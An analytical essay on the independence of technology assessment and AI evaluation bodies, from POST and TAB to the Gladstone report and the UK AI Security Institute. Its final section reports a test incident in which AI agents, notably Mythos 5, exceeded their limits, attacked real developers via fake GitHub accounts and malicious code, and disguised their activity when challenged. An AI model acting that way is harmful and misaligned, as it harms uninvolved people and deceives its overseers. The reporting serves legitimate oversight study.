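POST is best known for its POSTnotes, short briefings on scientific subjects. About 220 members of the Commons, roughly a third of the House, and 170 members of the Lords had signed up to receive every one. In a 2009 survey of 50 parliamentarians, more than 80% had used POSTnotes more than once in the past year, though the sample was small and members who liked the notes may have been more willing to answer. An ordinary member could pick up a POSTnote in a parliamentary library and use it in a debate the same afternoon, while most members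 of Congress had no such direct benefit from OTA.

### The Flemish institute

The Flemish parliament founded its institute by decree on 17 July 2000 and renamed it the Institute Society and Technology in 2008. Eight members of parliament from different parties sat on the board with eight outside experts, and one of the politicians chaired it. The institute set its own yearly programme after consulting parliamentary committees and others. Its four to six researchers organised hearings, consensus conferences, plays and technology festivals. They advised politicians on their options without recommending which to choose.

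In November 2010 the Flemish parliament's governing Bureau set up a working group of politicians to review three of the four institutes attached to parliament, namely the technology institute, the Flemish Peace Institute and the Children's Rights Commissariat. The Green representative walked out in May 2011, complaining that the group was prejudiced and had jumped too quickly to closing institutes. On 24 October 2011 the Bureau decided to end the technology institute's activities by 31 December 2012. Some later accounts attribute the decision to the Flemish government and date it to 2012, but Research Professional News' *Flemish parliament decides to close research based advice centre* (2011) confirms the earlier date and shows that the decision was parliament's.

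The official reason was that parliament should not finance research that others could do better. EPTA reports that the working group planned to keep the advisory role but give it to a committee of politicians and scientists, as in Catalonia. Parliament dropped that idea within months. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research, with a significant part of the budget, to VITO, a technological research organisation that works for customers. The public therefore saved less than the institute's full cost, and parliament lost its own adviser. VITO also develops technology, so its assessors might have to judge technology their colleagues were working on.

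The Danish ministry had made almost the opposite argument. According to Hennen and Nierling, it wanted the money for strategic research and said that the Danish Board of Technology did not do research. Either argument can be used to cut funding for a body that is part adviser and part research institute, which suggests that neither fully explains why politicians thought they could do without these bodies.

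Part of the explanation in Flanders may be political. Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues, in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, trace Flemish technology assessment to the 1980s, when socialists and trade unions objected to a government campaign for high technology. As a concession to the unions, the government set up a foundation to study the social effects of technology. Socialists and greens also initiated the later parliamentary institute, so other parties may never have regarded it as theirs. That is a reasonable inference from the institute's origins, but Delvenne and colleagues do not show that the other parties' attitude decided the vote.

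| Decision | TAB | POST | Flemish institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Parties and committees propose topics; the research committee decides | A board with a majority of parliamentarians | The institute, after consulting committees and others |
| Assessors | KIT appoints the director, who hires the staff | Permanent specialists and visiting fellows | A director and a small research staff |
| Money | The Bundestag, by contract | Learned societies and foundations, then Parliament | The Flemish parliament |
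| Continuation | Contracts of about five years | Permanent since 2000 | The parliament's Bureau ended it in 2011–12 |

### What protected the survivors

Low cost cannot have been enough to protect POST, because the Flemish institute and the Danish board were also cheap. Politicians looking for a quick saving may even prefer to close a small body, because few people will notice.

Formal cross-party ownership was not enough either. The Flemish institute had politicians from several parties on its board, and OTA's board had equal numbers from each party. TAB may benefit more from cross-party ownership because a representative of each party helps choose every study and accept every report. A party that has helped shape TAB's programme for two years will find it harder to dismiss the results as its opponents' propaganda. The unanimous vote of 2018 fits this explanation, although committees also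 vote unanimously on matters their members don't care about.

Usefulness to individual members seems to have mattered most. POST had hundreds of regular readers in Parliament. Demand for TAB's studies has long exceeded its capacity, and in one earlier round members suggested nearly 70 topics for 12 places. Proposing a topic takes little effort, so these requests are weaker evidence than regular use, but they show that many members know what TAB is for. Danish members, by contrast, seldom asked their board for a project. In Flanders, parliament soon abandoned even its plan to keep the advisory role, which suggests that few members had come to depend on the advice.

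TAB's contract offers another kind of protection, because a dissatisfied Bundestag can change the terms, add a partner or choose another institute without deciding whether it wants technology assessment at all. The Flemish working group had no routine alternative to closure, although it could presumably have proposed one.

### Whether caution keeps an office alive

TAB and POST may have survived because they took care not to upset anyone. TAB's rules make this plausible. If any party can block a topic, the most awkward studies may never begin, and authors who need every party to accept a report may soften it without being asked. Delvenne and colleagues warn that technology assessment can lose its power to change policy once it has to serve every faction.

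The Flemish parliament reviewed three institutes at the same time, which offers something close to a test. Van Oudheusden (2013), in *The Politics of Independence and Neutrality*, found that the technology institute had repeatedly avoided taking a stance to protect its reputation for independence. Parliament abolished only that institute, whose former director said afterwards that "independence also means that nobody will defend you when you are in trouble". The press paid considerably more attention to the other two institutes, whose causes, peace and children's rights, are easy to explain.

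The comparison is imperfect because Van Oudheusden also describes the institute's strong connection to parties on the left. That connection may have let opponents associate it with the left, while its silence on contested questions gave the left little to defend. Van Oudheusden also co-wrote Delvenne's article, so the two sources are not independent. But the case counts against the idea that caution is enough to save an office, as does the closure of OTA, which offered options instead of recommendations.

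The surviving offices have published some unwelcome findings. A TAB study published in January 2025 found no foreseeable prospect of nuclear fusion contributing significantly to Germany's energy transition or climate targets. TAB's host, which grew partly out of a nuclear research centre, had no obvious reason to welcome that finding. In the Netherlands, the Rathenau Instituut found that Dutch investment in priority fields such as nanotechnology and genomics had not improved the country's international position in them. The government, which funds the institute, probably did not welcome this conclusion, though according to EPTA the research community argued about it most. A ministerial decree guarantees the institute's autonomy, including over its money.

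These reports show that an office can publish bad news and survive, but they provide no evidence about the studies it never started. To find out whether TAB's parties screen out awkward subjects, a researcher would need to compare the proposals they rejected with those they accepted.

### What they have asked about AI

TAB responded quickly to ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and the research committee commissioned a study on 10 February 2023, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*. The committee allowed two months for a detailed overview of such models and their technical, social and ethical effects. Albrecht delivered the study, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023), on 21 April, in time for the committee's public session on 26 April.

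The risks it covered included misuse, discrimination and a loss of trust in information, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag*. Albrecht could cover these using published research and a product that anyone could try. The committee had not asked what the model could do without its safeguards, which would have required OpenAI's help to answer. TAB has since introduced shorter studies for urgent subjects, partly because this one went well. A parliamentary office can therefore work much faster than OTA's usual two years if its client asks for an overview rather than new evidence.

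One of these shorter studies, which TAB presented to the committee in December 2025, dealt with deepfakes, realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. Like all TAB's studies, it began with a request from within the Bundestag. It examined how deepfakes affect the law and people's trust in information, looked for gaps in the law, and found harm in many areas alongside some benefits for education and entertainment. But its main question was which measures could limit abuse "without slowing innovation". This framing favours one policy aim before anyone has weighed the evidence. A strict rule that prevented a great deal of fraud would fail this test if it slowed a few companies down.

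European offices also choose AI topics together. In 2024 their network, EPTA, published a joint report on AI and democracy for its annual conference in Oslo. The report covered elections, public debate, the use of AI by parliaments and public bodies, and ways to keep AI under democratic control. TAB wrote the German chapter. The network set the subject itself, so no single government could narrow it, but no particular law or decision depended on the findings.

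The Austrian parliament gets regular briefs on emerging subjects from the Austrian Academy of Sciences' technology assessment institute, which writes them with TAB's parent institute in Karlsruhe. ÖAW-ITA's *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) covers the risk that AI will erode workers' skills and make it harder to start a career. ÖAW-ITA (2024), an earlier brief updated in November 2025, warned that Europe could become still more dependent on global companies for language models. Another brief, on generative AI, advised against using it in most professional settings and warned of malicious code in thousands of variants and fraud tailored to millions of people. That advice is firm, but agreement between German and Austrian reports is not fully independent confirmation, because the same Karlsruhe institute is involved in both countries.

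Most of this work concerns AI's effects on society, which outsiders can study reasonably well. TAB's programme for 2026 and 2027 continues this focus with studies of AI in healthcare, culture and the media. It also includes a study of the potential and risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. None of the listed studies is specifically about people losing control of AI systems, though the one on agents may touch on it.

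A study on AI and biotechnology that the Bundestag commissioned in 2024 or 2025 comes closest to a frontier AI risk assessment. It covers how combining the two could help biological weapons spread, and how research rules, regulation and international cooperation could prevent this. TAB can review the scientific literature and commission reports from biologists, but it has not described any arrangement like AISI's for testing companies' unreleased models. Without one, it would have to rely on other people's tests to judge how much help a particular model gives.

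## Reports by outside experts for the US State Department and California

Offices like TAB answer repeated requests from the same client, but a government can also commission a single report from outsiders and end the relationship there. The US State Department paid Gladstone AI, a four-person company, for a report on the dangers of advanced AI, which came out in March 2024. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked a group of scholars how the state should govern AI. A one-off commission supposedly lets the author write freely, with no future contract to protect, and lets the government disown a report it dislikes.

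### How Gladstone got the commission

Gladstone's business was briefing American officials on AI, and it had helped create the demand for the report. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, two of Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, began giving these briefings in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were serious but said another department was responsible. Late that year the brothers found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau, and in October 2022 it invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

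The invitation was almost certainly the State Department's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022). It doesn't name Gladstone, but the office, the date and the sum all match. The department offered one award of up to $250,000 to any US-based company, university or non-profit. The award is described as a contract in press reports but as a cooperative agreement in the notice. Bidders had to assess the "proliferation and security risks" of advanced AI, especially during research and development, and to cover accidents, including those caused by misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

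By then Gladstone had already spent months explaining to the client why AI risk needed assessing. Others could bid, but Gladstone presumably had a head start. The choice of client also mattered, and a labour ministry would have received a very different report for the same $250,000. An office that works on weapons of mass destruction was likely to ask how AI resembles them, and the finished report concentrates on two risks: that people will use AI as a weapon, and that developers will lose control of it.

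### The action plan

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on conversations over thirteen months with more than 200 people from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud computing companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI companies. Harris, Harris and Beall delivered the 247-page report to the State Department in February 2024.

They wanted the government to start with interim safeguards and export controls, and to use the time gained to prepare a licensing law. A new federal agency would then set two thresholds of computing power. Leading companies would need permission to train or release a model above the lower threshold, and training above the higher one would be illegal. They suggested, as an example, setting the higher threshold just above the computing power used to train GPT-4 and Gemini, the best models of the time. They also wanted the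 authorities to urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, the numbers that a model learns in training, with prison as a possible penalty. Treaties and an international agency would follow.

The plan measures its trade-offs by a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matches the current best. Its sample rules aim for 18 months for a model like GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Under the plan, regulators would choose their own figure, depending on how much warning contingency planners need.

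Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs. Its policy was to impose extra reporting and regulatory requirements on them. Allen also wondered whether a ban on open models would send their developers to Europe. Both objections concern the proposed remedies, so a reader could accept them and still agree with the report's assessment of the danger.

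### Evidence from private conversations

Measures this drastic needed strong evidence, and much of Gladstone's evidence came from interviews. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that the firm asked experts at leading AI companies to estimate the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone described the estimates as informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, but this is only weak evidence that the estimates were too high, because even the highest implied an 80% chance of no incident.

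According to VentureBeat, one critic on social media said that a Twitter poll would have produced more representative data. That is a fair criticism of the percentages, since worried employees were probably more eager to talk. It applies less to the interviews about working practices, because even an unrepresentative employee who has seen a security lapse can establish that it happened.

Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times (2024) about AI company staff who took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work, but nobody else can check the story because his firm, to protect its sources, would not say which companies its findings concerned. Informal contacts made the firm less dependent on the companies for access, since employees could describe things their employers might have preferred to keep quiet. But because the firm didn't name the companies, none of them could contest a particular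 finding, and the findings hurt the reputations of careful companies as much as those of careless ones.

A review by named experts might have made up for some of this. Harris and colleagues mention "expert-vetted assumptions" and consultation on their proposals, but their executive summary describes no formal outside review of the finished plan. In the summary, they concede that some recommendations may be flawed and ask specialists to vet them, which left that vetting until after the press coverage. The data scientist David Bader, an outsider who then read the plan for the press, saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

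### The authors' interests

Beall, who had already left Gladstone, launched Americans for AI Safety on the day the report came out. The group was a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to influence American elections. It hoped to raise millions of dollars and wanted Congress to pass an AI safety law by the end of 2024.

Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the State Department had wanted a "neutral source of expert technical analysis". He said Gladstone had taken no outside funding, had no ties to any organisation with a stake in the result, and played no part in the timing of Beall's launch. Beall praised the report to the same reporter and added, "now, the real work begins". Harris may well be right about the timing. Beall may also have started campaigning because of what the interviews revealed, which would not be a sign of bias. But it is hard to present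 a plan as neutral analysis when one of its three authors is already raising money to get such measures into law.

Other critics focused on the authors' associations. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* found a strong resemblance between the plan and proposals from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has become preoccupied with AI catastrophe. The resemblance may explain where the plan's ideas came from, but it does not show whether they are good. Some critics had interests of their own. William Falcon, who called the claim about open-source AI "very silly", ran a company that makes an open-source platform for AI developers.

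The assessor was a more plausible source of bias than the AI industry or the department. The Harris brothers were convinced of the danger before they had a client, they sold briefings about it, and they recommended that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. A report that found little danger would therefore have hurt their business. The result does not look like industry capture. Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that the industry had worked to bring it about, and the report's plan would have stopped the largest AI companies from training larger models. The department did not visibly bend the report towards a policy of its own either.

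### California's working group

Newsom named three people to lead the Californian study: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They recruited scholars from their own institutions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors, all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie, who took part in a personal capacity. The opening pages give each person's employer but not the source of any funding or anyone's financial interests, which readers would want to know because university computer scientists often have ties to AI companies.

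The group released a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. Twenty-four named experts reviewed the draft, and the leaders then collected comments from a wider range of people through a feedback form. The final version summarizes the criticism and the resulting changes. This process was far more open than Gladstone's, but some reviewers had ties to the group. Eleven of the 24 worked at Berkeley or Stanford. Another, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had led the international report on AI safety from which the group took most of its account of the risks.

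Newsom had asked how to support the "deployment, use, and governance" of generative AI and how to minimise material risks. The group took this to mean mainly frontier models. It left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental effects of data centres and many specific kinds of misuse. It declined to argue for or against any particular law, including the bill Newsom had vetoed.

The group included evidence awkward for the governor. Its members wrote that models had improved rapidly since his veto, and that evidence of some of the gravest risks had grown even since their March draft. OpenAI had reported in April that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. For both examples, the group relied on the companies' own documents about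 their products.

### The case for outside assessors

Bommasani and colleagues call outside risk assessment essential. They define a third party as someone with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer, which excludes consultants the company hires. They argue that thousands of people would be willing to test models, far more than any company employs, and that their varied backgrounds would help them find problems the company's own staff had missed. Companies' terms of service often forbid this kind of research, and testers who ignore them can lose their accounts or face legal action. Bommasani and colleagues support the safe harbour that more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for in March 2024, which would promise testers legal protection like that available to people who look for security flaws in software.

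A safe harbour protects people who test models they can already reach. Researchers could attack the Heron model as sold without fearing a lawsuit, but they still couldn't examine the version without safeguards. For tests before release, the group wanted companies to disclose how much time and access outside testers had, whether the company paid them, and whether it restricted what they could publish. Readers could then judge a tester's independence in access, money and control over the text, but companies would not have to let any testers in.

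The group supports its case with the histories of oil and tobacco, but these are better evidence for making companies disclose their internal findings than for outside testing. From the 1960s to the 1980s, oil companies predicted global warming accurately in private while stressing the uncertainty in public. The group thinks outside assessment could have changed their incentives, but it also notes that the companies' findings matched those of independent academics. With tobacco, independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, but American cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966. In both cases, outsiders had already assessed the harm but lacked proof that the companies privately agreed with them. The argument for outside testing is stronger with AI, because outsiders could study smokers and the climate without the companies' help but can't study an unreleased model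 that way.

### Whether a single commission frees the author

| Decision | Gladstone report | California report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The department set it after Gladstone's briefings | The governor set it; the group narrowed it |
| Assessors | The winner of an open competition | Three leaders named by the governor, who recruited colleagues |
| Money | Up to $250,000 from the department | No funder named in the opening pages |
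| Access | Interviews with people willing to talk | Published research and companies' own documents |
| Text | The authors took responsibility for the contents | The authors revised a published draft after comments |
| Continuation | One report | One report |

Harris and colleagues proposed a plan that went far beyond government policy, so they did not seem to be trying to please a cautious client. But Gladstone still had a reason to care what the department thought. On 1 April 2024, three weeks after publication, the same office advertised another AI project in the State Department's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2024). It was worth up to $2 million, eight times as much as the first, and companies could apply. According to the State Department's full notice, a bidder's record on grants and agreements in the previous five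 years counted for 20% of the score. Officials were to assess whether past projects had met their objectives, kept to their terms and finished on time. An unwelcome conclusion should therefore not have lowered a bidder's score, although the people scoring the bids would remember it.

Gladstone AI also had other customers. In a press release for its later policy guide for Congress, it described the plan as "State Department-commissioned" and quoted a former homeland security adviser who praised its briefings. After a contract with one agency ends, a small consultancy can still depend on its reputation with the rest of the government.

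The Californian scholars had less need of further commissions because they had other jobs, although Chayes was a dean at a public university that the state helps to fund. But the British academics in the LSE group's survey had found that a secure job does not stop a client from interfering.

A one-off commission also gives a government a lot of influence before the work begins. Even if it cannot pressure an author later, it can choose one whose opinions it already knows. The State Department had heard Gladstone's views before it invited bids, and Newsom could choose anyone he liked. Selecting for opinions is harder with a permanent office, whose staff stay in place when the question changes.

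### Whether it frees the commissioner

A disclaimer on the first page of Gladstone's plan states that the views are the authors' and not the department's or the government's. An official repeated this to CNN after publication, and the department did not answer TIME's questions about the report or about whether it had decided to monitor AI. So the department could disown the plan with no obvious harm to itself. The disclaimer doesn't show that the department disliked the contents, since the authors delivered the plan with the disclaimer already in it.

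The public took less notice of the disclaimer. TIME's headline attributed the warning to a "Government-Commissioned Report", and CNN's named the State Department. Readers had made a similar mistake with Ashton Carter's missile-defence paper for OTA. The State Department's name gave Gladstone authority, and the department became associated with a proposal it had never endorsed, prison sentences for publishing model weights.

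The department was also free to use the parts of the report it liked. Its $2 million project was meant to protect AI developers against theft and leaks, one of the main concerns in Gladstone's plan, but officials may have thought of the project before they read the report. Because the department didn't have to respond to the recommendations, outsiders can't tell whether it adopted one and rejected the others, or never seriously considered any of them.

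Newsom would have found it harder to disown his report because he had chosen its leaders, but he also had less reason to. One of its main principles is that policy should balance AI's benefits against its material risks, which a governor could cite when signing or vetoing a bill. The report is more specific about protecting whistleblowers and outside testers. If Newsom had vetoed a bill because it included those protections, he would have had to explain why he was ignoring experts he had picked.

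## The UK AI Security Institute

Gladstone relied on interviews, and the Californian scholars relied on published research and the companies' own documents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models itself, often before release and with some safeguards switched off. It could measure how many attacks on a model like Heron succeed with and without safeguards. But no British law requires companies to give AISI either version.

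### A research team inside a ministry

According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the idea for AISI came out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at a summit in Bletchley Park. The firms AISI would examine had therefore helped persuade the government that AI needed examining, much as Gladstone had briefed the State Department before winning its award. This isn't evidence of industry capture, since a company can sincerely want a competent outsider to check its own work and its rivals'.

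AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. It is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so ministers can rename, redirect or close it without parliament repealing a law. The Danish Board of Technology, which had a statute, closed only after a bill and a committee report.

Some of AISI's leaders have also worked directly for the prime minister. The Star reported in May 2026 that Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser on AI to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Holding both roles lets someone bring a worrying test result to the top of government quickly, but it also means that a person who helps run the tests may be advising on policies that the results could call into question.

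AISI isn't a regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot make a company share a model. Only legislation could give it that power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of this power among the gaps in British AI policy.

### From "safety" to "security"

When the government launched AISI in 2023, it said the institute would look at the whole range of risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The government announced that AISI would concentrate on risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

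Kyle said AISI's work would not change, and for the gravest risks this seems to have been true. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered models' growing ability to evade human control as well as their skill in hacking, chemistry and biology. But AISI now has little reason to investigate whether a model ranks job applicants unfairly because of their surnames, so such bias could go unreported without anyone suppressing a finding.

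One defence of the narrower remit is that universities and charities can test a released model for bias, but few can safely test whether it helps people build weapons. The change also suited the government, which wanted AI investment and good relations with a new American administration. On the day of the change, the government also published a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic about using AI in public services. If the change distorted AISI's work, that looks more like politicisation than capture, because the government had its own reasons for making it.

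### How a test before release works

Testing before release begins when a company agrees to provide a model. The company decides which version AISI sees, how long before launch, and which safeguards are removed. AISI then designs and runs the tasks and tells the company what it found. It has said since its early days that developers remain responsible for release decisions, so it can recommend fixes but can't order them or delay a launch.

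AISI can also use this access after a launch. For its cyber tests in July 2026, it had versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked the developers' cyber filters and were not on sale, according to Dunton (2026) in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

AISI mostly settles the terms of publication privately with each company, so outsiders have to infer them from what is published. In May 2024 AISI published results for five models but identified them only by colours. Later that year it named the models in two reports on joint tests with its American counterpart. Companies have published other findings in their own safety reports, where they choose what to quote. Readers can follow the general trend from anonymous results, but a customer choosing between two models can't tell which one did badly.

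The government also has some control over how people hear about the findings. According to MLex (2025), the trends report drew on tests of more than 30 models and found that testers could get past the safeguards of every one, though this now took them much longer. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said first that safeguards were improving and that AISI was working constructively with companies, and then, in a subordinate clause, that every system remained vulnerable. This was selective emphasis rather than censorship, since both statements were accurate and the full report was public.

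| Decision | Who makes it at AISI |
|---|---|
| Question | Ministers set the remit; AISI designs the tests |
| Assessors | AISI's own staff, who are civil servants |
| Money | The government; companies contribute to a separate fund for outside research |
| Access | Each company, and for a time in 2026 the White House |
| Text | AISI writes its reports; companies also publish some of its findings |
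| Continuation | Ministers can close AISI; a company can stop sharing models |

### The access dispute of September and October 2026

In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic had announced that the model, Mythos 5.1, was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the American government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

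On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) called this AISI's second setback of the month.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico,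 and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with their government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI's difficulties with Mythos 5.1 had begun earlier.

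The American security argument was reasonable in itself, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in government software, the government that sees it first has a head start in repairing them. But a company can send a model to two governments on the same day, so reviewing American systems didn't strictly require delaying AISI's access.

AISI already depended on companies for access to their models, and the dispute meant it needed a foreign government's approval too. British ministers could not have solved this just by improving relations with Anthropic. A British law requiring access might have helped, but it could also have left a company with contradictory instructions from London and Washington. The reversal allowed companies to share models again but did not require them to.

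AISI had published an embarrassing report about Mythos 5 on 4 August, about a month before the news that Anthropic had withheld the next version. Nothing suggests retaliation. Anthropic pointed to the American government in its announcement, and the White House request covered OpenAI too. But when access is voluntary, a company could punish AISI by withholding a model, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether that was the motive.

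### Money, research and staff

Companies don't pay AISI to test their models, so they lack the most obvious power that Gujarat's factories had over their auditors, but they have other ties to the institute.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind and AISI agreed to do joint safety research, with DeepMind sharing models, data and ideas. Such work gives AISI knowledge it could not easily get elsewhere. It also gives AISI researchers another reason to stay on good terms with a company, since a dispute over a test could delay their papers as well as the next test.

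Companies also contribute to the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched in July 2025 for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Early backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced a contribution of about £5.6 million. The money supports outside researchers rather than AISI's own tests. If OpenAI withdrew, AISI could keep testing OpenAI's models but would have less grant money for outside researchers.

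Staff move between the companies and AISI as well. Leung had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An institute that hired nobody with such experience would struggle to test a frontier model, but hiring from the companies also creates the conditions for the kind of influence that Kwak described. It can also make the institute more critical of the companies, since people may leave a company because they think it careless.

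AISI pays less than private companies, so some staff may expect to earn more at one later. As civil servants, AISI staff must not use their position or official information to further private interests. The government's business appointment rules also require many leavers to get approval for a new job, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. These rules work best against visible favours, such as a contract given to a future employer. They are less effective against a tester who calls a borderline result harmless because he hopes to work for the company in two years.

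Sunak, who founded AISI, became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that the official committee examining the appointment agreed he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector as prime minister. When he took the job, he had been out of office for more than a year and had no control over AISI. The job can't have changed what AISI did in 2023, but it gives sceptics a reason to wonder about AISI's relationship with Anthropic.

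### Matt Clifford and ARIA

A better-known conflict of interest in 2026 concerned the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it related to AI, but doesn't test companies' models for the government. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior job at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister on 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She called the job at Anthropic "a global lobbying role" and said combining the two roles was "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how it would stop Anthropic from learning commercially valuable information through ARIA.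 She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford recuse himself from certain decisions.

Recusal works well when a conflict affects only a few decisions. If ARIA were choosing between two battery projects, Clifford's job at Anthropic would hardly matter. The limits of recusal are less clear when so much of ARIA's research involves AI, because Anthropic could gain from a promising project or from knowing that a rival's project had failed. Onwurah's letter raises these problems but does not show that Clifford misused anything.

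The case provides little evidence about AISI's own independence. It could become more relevant if the government adopts Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal for AISI to plan large research programmes jointly with ARIA.

### A test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Some of the AI agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed it a week later in its *Incident Report*.

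The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network that AISI had built. AISI ran the task 122 times across seven models and found 19 actions outside the intended limits, in 10 of the runs. Nine of those runs were among Mythos 5's 43 attempts, and the tenth was by GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the worst run. After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 detected that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It found a project that the machine seemed to download software from. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 got past GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look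 harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

AISI's choices helped make this possible. It had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, and mistakes in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. It also had no purpose-built system for monitoring the test as it ran, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

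### Investigating one's own test

AISI had to explain why the model attacked strangers and why the test allowed it to. Because the test was its own, AISI had an obvious reason to focus on the model.

In August, AISI acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and said that live monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. It added that the mistakes in the instructions could not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went outside the limits even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

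The more detailed study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), came out in October and was mainly about the model. The AISI researchers recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advised testers to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a real failure even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

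This deprives companies of a convenient excuse, and the experiments seem a sensible way to check it. But simulated attacks can't show whether AISI's managers should have approved a live test without proper monitoring. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) refers readers to AISI's own separate account of its new security measures.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, defended the experiment to the magazine as "good science and reasonable practice". His company does similar work, so he has some interest in people accepting such tests. Yet he agreed that monitoring should have been running from the start, which makes this the safest criticism of AISI. AISI declined the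 magazine's interview requests, and the government didn't make its staff available either.

AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the incident, and that the two were still discussing the scope. Even if METR examined every action the agents took, its review could omit who approved the internet connection if that question was outside the scope. OTA had a related problem in 1984, when its director chose the referees for a paper that his own office had published.

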